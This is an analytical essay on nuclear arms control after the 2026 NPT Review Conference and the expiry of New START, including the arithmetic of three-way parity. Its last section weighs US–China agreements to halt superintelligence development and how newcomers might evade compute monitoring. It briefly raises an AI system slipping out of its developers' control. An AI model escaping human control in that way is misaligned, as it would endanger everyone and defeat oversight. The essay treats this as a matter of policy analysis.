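Article VI commits every member to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It grew out of an amendment that Mexico proposed in September 1967. According to a Canadian colleague in the ENDC records, even Mexico's delegate admitted that there were obvious limits to what the nuclear powers would accept in the treaty. Because of these limits, Article VI sets no dates or numbers. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that governments must conclude the negotiations, not just pursue them. Singh cited this opinion against the nuclear powers.

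The five can point to large reductions. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has a little over 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia, partly through treaties. But the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. That left the two countries' long-range weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly noted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

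That spring the NPT's members met in New York for four weeks to review the treaty, as they do about every five years. For the third time in a row, they failed to agree on a final document. The United States insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected that wording and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

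Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a deadlock over a single regional issue and thinks these conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House agrees that Iran was the main cause but thinks North Korea's weapons or the Russian-occupied nuclear power plant in Ukraine, among other issues, could have blocked the document instead.

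The nuclear powers' changes to the draft matter more for Article VI than the quarrel over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments while arguing about each other's arsenals. The text shrank from thirteen pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it lost its criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that "indefinite extension" of the treaty does not mean "indefinite possession" of the weapons. Singh had complained in 1998 that the 1995 extension did mean indefinite possession. The final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks, though the other members blocked an American attempt to remove support for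 the test ban.

Each nuclear power blamed others for the lack of negotiations. The United States said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, answered that Washington was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others and that China had no interest in such talks. Russia and China criticized Washington for not accepting a Russian offer to observe the New START limits for another year.

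Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires negotiation but sets no deadline for disarmament, so the size of the arsenals alone does not prove that anyone broke it. Refusing to negotiate, or deleting a call to begin negotiations, is much closer to a breach. China has less to cut than the United States, which may justify smaller or later reductions, but the duty to negotiate applies to every member. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the conference that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their promises whatever the nuclear powers did themselves.

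### Does being left out justify a bomb?

The nuclear rules could be made equal if the nuclear powers gave up their weapons or if everyone else acquired them. The inequality alone is not a reason to prefer either option. China argued for disarmament in 1963 but chose to acquire nuclear weapons itself, testing its first bomb in 1964.

The broken promise also does little for China's or India's case, because the nuclear powers made it to members of the NPT. China had tested before the treaty existed, and India never signed it. The countries with the best claim under Article VI are those that joined and gave up the bomb, and nearly all of them have stayed non-nuclear. After the 2026 conference, Ireland complained about the nuclear powers' inflexibility on behalf of itself, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, but none of the six threatened to build a weapon.

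A right to arm would also be hard to limit to a few countries. If China's bomb gave India a right to one, India's bomb gave the same right to Pakistan, which began testing 15 days after India's last test. As more countries get nuclear weapons, there are more pairs that could misread each other's actions or fight a nuclear war. Five countries make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, although most of those pairs have no reason to fight. Graham, who had led the American effort to extend the NPT, wrote with Shaw that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security (Graham and Shaw 1998).

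Singh's question about the West still needs an answer. The five nuclear powers can hardly argue that deterrence is safe for them but reckless for India. If they argue instead that every additional arsenal is dangerous, that also counts against their own weapons, and it can justify telling India not to build a bomb only if they are seriously trying to get rid of theirs.

Self-defense gives China and India a better case than equality does. China had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s and by 1964 could not rely on Soviet protection. India had lost a war to China, which then acquired the bomb, and the superpowers offered India nothing firmer than a Security Council resolution. But these arguments depend on how serious the threat was and whether a bomb would reduce it. They would apply to a threatened country even under fair rules, but not to a safe country that merely resented its lower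 status.

### China changes sides

China did not want nuclear equality for every country. In August 1963, more than a year before China's first nuclear test, Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that their countries should oppose both the superpowers' monopoly and the possibility that the United States would give India nuclear weapons.

After joining the NPT, China began to defend the rules it had attacked. It condemned India's 1998 tests. In Resolution 1172 that June, China and the rest of the Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons and said that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. At the 2026 conference China's delegate called the treaty "the cornerstone of international non-proliferation and nuclear disarmament".

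China could answer that by 1998 nearly every country had joined the NPT, so India was defying a much broader agreement than China had in 1964. But China had also tested against the wishes of most governments, and India could use the argument China made then, that agreements made by others could not take away a country's right to self-defense.

China's change of position does not refute its 1963 complaint about the nuclear monopoly, because such a complaint can be correct even if whoever makes it would rather join the monopoly than end it. The change does count against the 1964 prediction that breaking the monopoly would bring abolition closer. In the 62 years since China broke it, no nuclear power has agreed to give up its weapons under a general ban.

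India has changed less, because the NPT still does not recognize its weapons. But once armed, it too began to favor rules it found acceptable. Singh declared that India was now a nuclear-weapon state whether or not others granted it the title. He offered to make its testing halt legally binding and to negotiate a ban on producing more bomb material. Both would have let India keep its existing weapons.

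### A ban without the nuclear powers

In 2017 countries without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is much like the treaty China proposed in 1963. It forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Because the same rule applies to every member, it meets the complaint about inequality without allowing more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has 75 members and another 26 signatories. Together they make up a majority of the world's countries, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

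Neither China nor India has joined the treaty. The Permanent Mission of India in Geneva's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* says that India took no part in the negotiations, is not bound by the treaty and does not believe it contributes to customary international law, which can bind countries that haven't signed a treaty. India still calls for disarmament that is "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" (Ray, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*).

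The prohibition treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons program, presided. Unlike the NPT's members, they agreed on a declaration, which rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026). *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a way of helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

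Agreement was easier because no country taking part had nuclear weapons to give up. Even sympathetic observers doubt that the treaty can do much alone. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff told the members that their treaty had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. She urged them to press the United States, Russia and China to stop enlarging their arsenals and start negotiating.

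## Can limits made for two nuclear powers work for three?

Arms talks among the United States, Russia and China would face a problem that the US–Soviet treaties avoided. Two countries can agree to have equal arsenals, but three cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. Weaker three-way limits are possible, but nobody has negotiated any. The last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in February 2026. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen that November, they promised only to talk about nuclear risks and proliferation.

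### Why three cannot all have parity

Suppose two rivals have arsenals of A and B warheads, and each insists on at least as many as the other. Then A ≥ B and B ≥ A, so A = B. Any number satisfies both rivals if it is the same for each, so a treaty can set the limit at 10,000 warheads each or at 1,000.

With three countries, each may fear that the other two will join forces, and insist on matching both:

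A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A + C, and C ≥ A + B

Adding the first two conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which cannot be true if C is more than zero. Adding the other pairs shows that A and B must also be zero. All three countries can get what they want only if none of them has a bomb.

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. The table uses 5,000 each for the United States and Russia and 620 for China.

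| Country | Warheads | The other two combined | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 5,620 | 620 |
| Russia | 5,000 | 5,620 | 620 |
| China | 620 | 10,000 | 9,380 |

If all three built the warheads they lacked, the total would double from 10,620 to 21,240, and each would again have too few. Every later round of building would double the total again.

No government demands quite this. China has no history of seeking parity, as the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) points out, and Russia does not treat China as an enemy. But more realistic demands can conflict just as badly. For example, the United States might want to match Russia and China combined, while Russia might want to match the United States, Britain and France combined. The United States would then need 620 more warheads than Russia to account for China's arsenal, and Russia would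 need about 500 more than the United States to account for Britain's and France's. Even if China demanded nothing, the two demands would remain about 1,120 warheads apart, however many the United States and Russia built or scrapped.

Deep cuts would make the disagreement harder to ignore, because a gap of 1,120 is about a fifth of an arsenal of 5,000 but more than half of an arsenal of 2,000.

### When China was small enough to leave out

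The superpowers could leave China out of their treaties because its force was tiny next to theirs. In the mid-1980s China had about 150 of the world's 70,000 warheads, and nearly all the rest were American or Soviet. Each superpower could accept equality with the other and still have far more weapons than everyone else. In 2013, long after the Cold War, Russia and the United States each still had more nuclear weapons than the other seven nuclear-armed countries combined (Carnegie Endowment 2013).

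Leaving China out became harder partly because the treaties succeeded. China's 620 warheads would have been less than 1 percent of the world total in the mid-1980s. They are about 5 percent now, because the United States and Russia have scrapped so many of theirs. The other reason is China's own buildup. In 2020 its stockpile was about an eighth of the 1,550 warheads that the last US–Russian treaty let each side deploy. Today it is 40 percent of that number, and if China reaches 1,000 warheads, it will be nearly two-thirds.

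These percentages make China look stronger than it is. The treaty counted only long-range weapons ready for use, while the Chinese figure includes warheads in storage, where China keeps most of them. In *Arms Uncontrolled*, Wu (2024) warned that China could soon equal the American and Russian strategic arsenals, and that China and Russia together could easily outnumber the United States and its allies. The second prediction is closer to coming true. China has about an eighth as many warheads as either Russia or the United States, and its arsenal has grown more slowly since 2023. But Russia already has about as many warheads as the United States, so any sizable Chinese force gives Russia and China a combined lead.

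### The end of New START

The last treaty was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Both met the limits by 2018, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026.

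Four months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year while the two countries negotiated a replacement. President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was now impossible without China.

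In Geneva on 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026). He wanted a new agreement to address the rapid growth of China's nuclear arsenal and to cover all Russian nuclear weapons. New START had left out short-range weapons, and Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* quotes him calling Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage".

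Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, criticized this policy as incoherent in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026). He said the president was giving up limits on Russia because he wanted to "do something" about China. Giving up the limits did not bring China closer to negotiating. Beijing repeated the same week that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage", according to AFP's *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026).

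Washington had reasons to refuse Putin's offer. With inspections suspended, it could not have checked Russian warhead numbers as closely as before. The old limits would also have prevented the United States from loading many spare warheads onto missiles it already has, which is its quickest way to respond to China. Whether refusing was worth giving up a year of limits on Russia depends on whether the United States needs those extra warheads.

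### China's condition and Russia's

China has traditionally said that it will negotiate only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that Beijing calls three-way talks "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the other two arsenals are so much larger. The United States and Russia would each have to scrap about seven of every eight warheads to come down to China's level.

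On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump described less demanding terms, telling Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He may have been paraphrasing the Chinese loosely. Giving up 2,000 would leave the United States with about 3,000, nearly five times as many as China but 2,000 fewer than Russia, unless Russia cut too. Trump said the country needed only "about ten" but that such a cut was "a hard thing to do".

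China may also be using its condition of "deep cuts" to gain time, since the phrase is vague enough that Beijing can always ask for more. Feng argues that China trades the promise of talks for concessions on other matters. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control for the first time in nearly five years, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump has still not approved a $14 billion arms package for the island that Congress cleared in January 2026. Even if China is stalling, its complaint about unequal arsenals has some merit, because a freeze at today's numbers would leave it outnumbered eight to one by each of the other two powers.

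Russia says it respects China's position, and it demands that British and French nuclear weapons be taken into account. At a forum in Doha on 5 December 2026, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia has no military alliance with China, while the United States has one with Britain and France. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes him as saying that Moscow therefore cannot ignore their arsenals. The Atlantic Council notes that the Soviet Union used to make the same demand.

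Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the treaty department of Russia's defense ministry, told Averre that New START was "the ideal". He thinks nuclear arms control should be between equals, and that if China joins, so should Britain, France, India and Pakistan. In his view, each country has different enemies to deter. Russia worries about the United States, Britain and France, and China about the United States and India. He also sees no reason to open Russia's whole arsenal to British inspectors in return for inspecting a few submarines.

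Lavrov is right that the alliances differ, but that does little to reassure American planners. Nicolò Fasola of the research group RAND Europe told Averre that Russia and China do not aim to deter each other, so both can point their weapons at the United States. Washington and Moscow each want the weapons of the other's partners counted. Britain and France could also tell Moscow what China tells Washington, that their forces are too small to limit. If every country that Moscow and Washington want at the talks came, the talks would include the same five countries that the Soviet Union tried to bring together in 1971.

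### Does the United States need more warheads?

The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy warns of a "simultaneity problem", in which American adversaries act together in several regions. Analysts disagree about whether this calls for a larger nuclear arsenal.

Andrew Krepinevich, an American defense analyst, argues in Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* that three large nuclear powers will be less stable than two, with more risk of an arms race and more temptation to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. London Review of Books' *The Three Bomb Problem* quotes his conclusion, which agrees with the arithmetic above, that the three cannot each match the combined arsenals of the other two. One country could do so if the others let it, and some Americans want an arsenal larger than China's and Russia's combined. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*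 calls that a "tragic mistake" because it would take money from conventional forces.

A smaller increase has more support. The Atlantic Council estimates that the United States will probably have to expand its arsenal significantly if it keeps planning its forces as it does now. It says the easiest way would be to add one to two thousand reserve warheads to existing missiles and bombers, and it expects that China and Russia would then feel pressure to respond.

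In a *Foreign Affairs* article, the nuclear policy specialists Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argue that the danger is greatly exaggerated, even if Russia and China attacked at the same time. The London Review of Books contrasts their argument with Krepinevich's.

Much of the disagreement is about what the weapons should be able to hit. If the aim is to destroy enemy missiles before they can be launched, every new Chinese silo is another target. China has about 320 silos in its three new fields. A planner who assigned two warheads to each silo and kept every weapon aimed at Russia would need 640 more warheads, over 40 percent of the former New START limit.

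If the aim is to retaliate, the number of warheads needed depends much less on how many the rivals have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia and China together destroy every American silo, bomber base and port, but 400 warheads survive on submarines at sea. If 150 are enough to devastate either country, the United States can strike back at both and still have 100 left. China could double its arsenal without changing this result, unless it also learned to find the submarines.

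This supports Glaser, Acton and Fetter on deterring an all-out attack, but it is less conclusive about a war that starts small. A president who had used many weapons against one rival would still need enough weapons to deter the other, and might want to limit the damage to American cities by destroying missiles on the ground. More warheads could help with both. But China probably built its silos because it feared losing its missiles to an American first strike, and aiming hundreds more warheads at those silos would give it a reason to build more.

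An arms race is still not certain. *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* finds that since the Cold War, the United States, Russia and China have mostly not built nuclear weapons in response to one another's, except perhaps shorter-range ones. But it predicts that the United States will have to expand its forces to keep its present strategy, and that whether a race follows will depend on how Russia and China react.

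### Limits that three could accept

Equal ceilings for three countries are arithmetically possible, but they would let Russia and China together have twice as many weapons as the United States. Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution think this makes a deal based on parity impossible. Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once* summarizes their argument that Washington will not let both rivals match it and that the rivals will not accept a combined total below the American one.

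Some arrangements can meet both conditions. Today's stockpiles do, since Russia roughly matches the United States, China does not, and Russia and China together have more than the United States. But a treaty preserving this balance would need a much lower ceiling for China. Countries have accepted unequal ceilings before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, and it lasted until Japan, unhappy with its lower rank, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China would probably want at least the right to catch up later, or cuts by the others in the meantime.

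Limiting only launchers would reduce the inequality. China's 320 new silos are 40 percent of the 800 launchers and bombers that New START allowed, while its warheads are only about 12 percent of the American stockpile. Countries can count silos by satellite, without inspectors, which is one reason the first US–Soviet agreements limited launchers. But such a treaty would not limit warheads, so the United States could add the thousand or more that the Atlantic Council describes without building any launchers.

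China has perhaps 34 warheads on launchers, so it could accept New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads without giving up anything, and still build as many more as it liked for storage. A lower ceiling for China could at least commit it to its current practice of storing warheads, but the United States and Russia could trust that commitment only if China let inspectors look at its missiles.

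All three could also settle for assured retaliation, which requires n × s ≥ r, where n is the number of warheads in an arsenal, s is the share that survives an attack and r is the number needed to retaliate. If r were 100 and s were 20 percent, both invented for illustration, the United States and Russia would each have 1,000 warheads left and China would have 124. All three would meet the condition with very unequal forces.

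The required numbers can still change. If better American weapons cut China's surviving share to 10 percent, an arsenal of 620 warheads would leave China with 62, and it would need 1,000 to be safe. Missile defenses would raise that number further by shooting down some of the surviving warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects Russia and China to bring up Trump's Golden Dome in any future talks. A government that wanted China to stop at 620 might therefore have to limit its own missile defenses as well as its warheads.

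### Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. Their declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points: reform of the United Nations, oil products, the International Criminal Court and, last, nuclear weapons. The three agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

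Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration neither limited anyone's arsenal nor set out steps toward doing so. Its sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

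Before the meeting, Gottemoeller had suggested that the three leaders agree on a broad framework for disarmament talks, without numbers or dates. They promised only a dialogue on risks, which need not deal with the size of arsenals. NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had set a lower standard, saying that a commitment to expert talks with clear instructions to begin them would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but announced no instructions. Kimball said that the meeting could at best begin a process, and that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater".

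Talks about risks could still be useful. An agreement on accidental nuclear war, like the one Kissinger was willing to make with China in 1971, does not require settling how many warheads each country may have. China is also more open to talks than it was that year, when it rejected the Soviet plan for a five-power conference. This time China hosted the meeting, and Xi's published statement called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons without repeating the demand that the two largest powers cut first. He may have softened China's position, or he may have left the demand out only to be a good host.

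Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. According to Kommersant, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said on 20 November that he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among the three powers, though the leaders' meeting might bring detailed discussion closer. In Doha two weeks later, Lavrov doubted that even a return to New START would be useful. He said Moscow first had to reassess the situation, including France's plan to involve other European countries in its nuclear deterrence.

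## Would a US–China agreement on AI hold as others catch up?

Trump and Xi also met on their own in Shenzhen, where they discussed artificial intelligence (AI) among other subjects. The United States and China lead the world in AI, much as Washington and Moscow led in nuclear weapons in 1963. Some researchers want the two governments to stop anyone from building a system too powerful to control. Third parties could upset such an agreement, and this time they could be companies as well as countries. The two governments could probably hold most of them back for a few years, because advanced AI depends on chips from a few suppliers. But holding them back would get harder every year, because better methods let people do the same work with fewer chips.

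### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group in California, has produced a detailed draft of such an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think nobody yet knows how to build one that would not threaten human survival.

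Companies train an AI model by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a simple calculation. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

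Inspectors could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. They would also ban research into more powerful training methods and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

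The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement. New decisions would need both votes, and either member could veto the technical staff's proposals. The council could admit other powerful countries later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly.

Under the draft agreement, countries that stayed out would get no advanced AI chips and no machines for making them. If one tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft borrows much from the NPT, but that treaty has stayed in force even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear bombs. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear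 war, so by that standard the agreement would have to prevent every one.

They therefore do not think a deal between two countries is enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but the rest of the world did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Fear instead of punishment

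Others put less weight on punishing cheaters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by Americans who want to race China to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

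Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating. A country about to lose its deterrent would have good reason to bomb its rival's data centers and chip factories first. A country that won the race might lose control of a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

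Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by cheating if the other holds back, and each will race only if it expects the other to. An agreement needs good inspections more than penalties, because a government that is sure its rival is complying has no reason to cheat.

Third parties make this trust harder to achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gets 4 points if everyone holds back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if it races along with others, and 0 if it holds back while someone else races. If q is the chance that everyone else holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one half. A government with one rival therefore needs to be just over 50 percent sure that the rival will hold back, but with ten independent rivals it would have to be more than 93 percent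 sure of each, because 0.93¹⁰ is a little under one half.

The argument also depends on everyone fearing the same thing. Khrushchev never admitted to sharing Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb, and a company's founders might believe they can control what frightens everyone else. And if AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to keep up, so no country would get a decisive advantage. That would weaken the case for racing, but also the fear that is supposed to sustain the agreement.

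### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how countries could deter each other without an agreement. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the major powers are already in this position, and that knowing this should discourage them from seeking dominance.

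In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticized the comparison between sabotaging AI projects and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project pre-emptively, while still guessing how far the rival had got. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and governments may disagree about when a project has gone too far.

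A defender could answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would provoke an attack, since a government that is unsure may be more cautious. This is plausible between two governments that watch each other closely, but less convincing with ten or twenty projects, some of them at companies that do not see themselves as part of a contest between states.

The plan would make preventive attack a permanent policy, and Robert Johnson's objection that a raid on China would delay the country's nuclear program by only a few years applies to it. The delay could be even shorter for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that lost 70 percent of its chips could make up for the loss in about 13 months through better methods alone. An attack that also killed researchers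 or destroyed chip factories would cause a longer delay, but it would also be much more likely to start a war.

### Could anyone spot a newcomer?

Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because many countries have uranium deposits but a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and the large data centers that house them are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where these data centers are. All three plans depend on being able to find them. The council would also have inspectors, while saboteurs would have to rely on spies.

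Inspectors who find a data center still have to determine what it is being used for. Scher and colleagues want them to have continuing physical access to the chips, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make a ban easy to verify, but Scher and colleagues seem closer to the truth. Reactors and enrichment plants pose a similar problem because they can be used to produce electricity or bombs, although nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium.

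The larger problem is that the amount of compute to look for keeps shrinking, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1964. The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need to train a model as capable as one made with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. These times are based on an estimate that the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, and on the chips running at full speed. In practice they would take perhaps twice as long.

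| Years after the agreement | Training needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |

After five years, a model at the original limit would fall below the reporting threshold. The council could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and do not want it, so they would also ban research, though a government can hide a few mathematicians more easily than a data center.

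A newcomer might also take a route that nobody is watching, as China did when it used uranium while American analysts were looking for plutonium. For example, a developer can cheaply train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement they propose might not survive a new kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

### What a published model changes

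Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify the model. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best closed ones. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later it led open-weight models on an independent index, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

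The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model Moonshot gave away was still far better at hacking than its previous one, which had scored 33 percent.

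No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Unlike China's uranium, which Pakistan could not have copied, a model can be copied for almost nothing. The draft therefore does not ban the use of models released before the agreement, only retraining them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Using models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An ability that only rich laboratories can afford can thus quickly become available to almost anyone. However, these are the costs of running a model, not training one, so they do not show that a newcomer could build the next leading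 model.

An agreement that allowed companies to publish powerful models would therefore protect a lead of only months. To protect a longer lead, Washington and Beijing would have to stop their own companies from publishing such models before they tried to restrain other countries' companies.

### Can a chip ban buy enough time?

Withholding chips would be much less dangerous than bombing, and the United States is already trying it on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under license. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules, including those on Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

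China has responded to the chip ban much as it did to the end of Soviet help in 1960. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and he thought it was "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that the policy works. But even if he is right about the chips, the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, so the ban has delayed China's models much less than its chipmaking.

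Smaller countries would find a ban harder to overcome, especially if China helped enforce it. If Washington and Beijing both refused to sell, a newcomer would have almost nowhere to buy chips in quantity. Controlling Taiwan's factories would be awkward, since China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a member of the NPT but accepts international inspections through a separate agreement.

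### Whom would the two leaders restrain?

Washington and Moscow never wanted to act against China at the same time. The draft is meant to avoid that problem by fixing limits in advance. Nobody would have to judge whether a project was dangerous, because a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the rules no matter who did it.

The two governments would still have to agree on how to respond to a suspected violation. The council must approve special inspections, and new decisions need both members' votes, so either government could protect a friendly country by withholding its vote, and each would have such countries to protect. Washington could not persuade France to join the test ban in 1963, and under this agreement it might have to threaten an ally with sanctions over a data center. The draft leaves both governments free to gather their own intelligence, so one could at least discover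 a violation that the other preferred to ignore.

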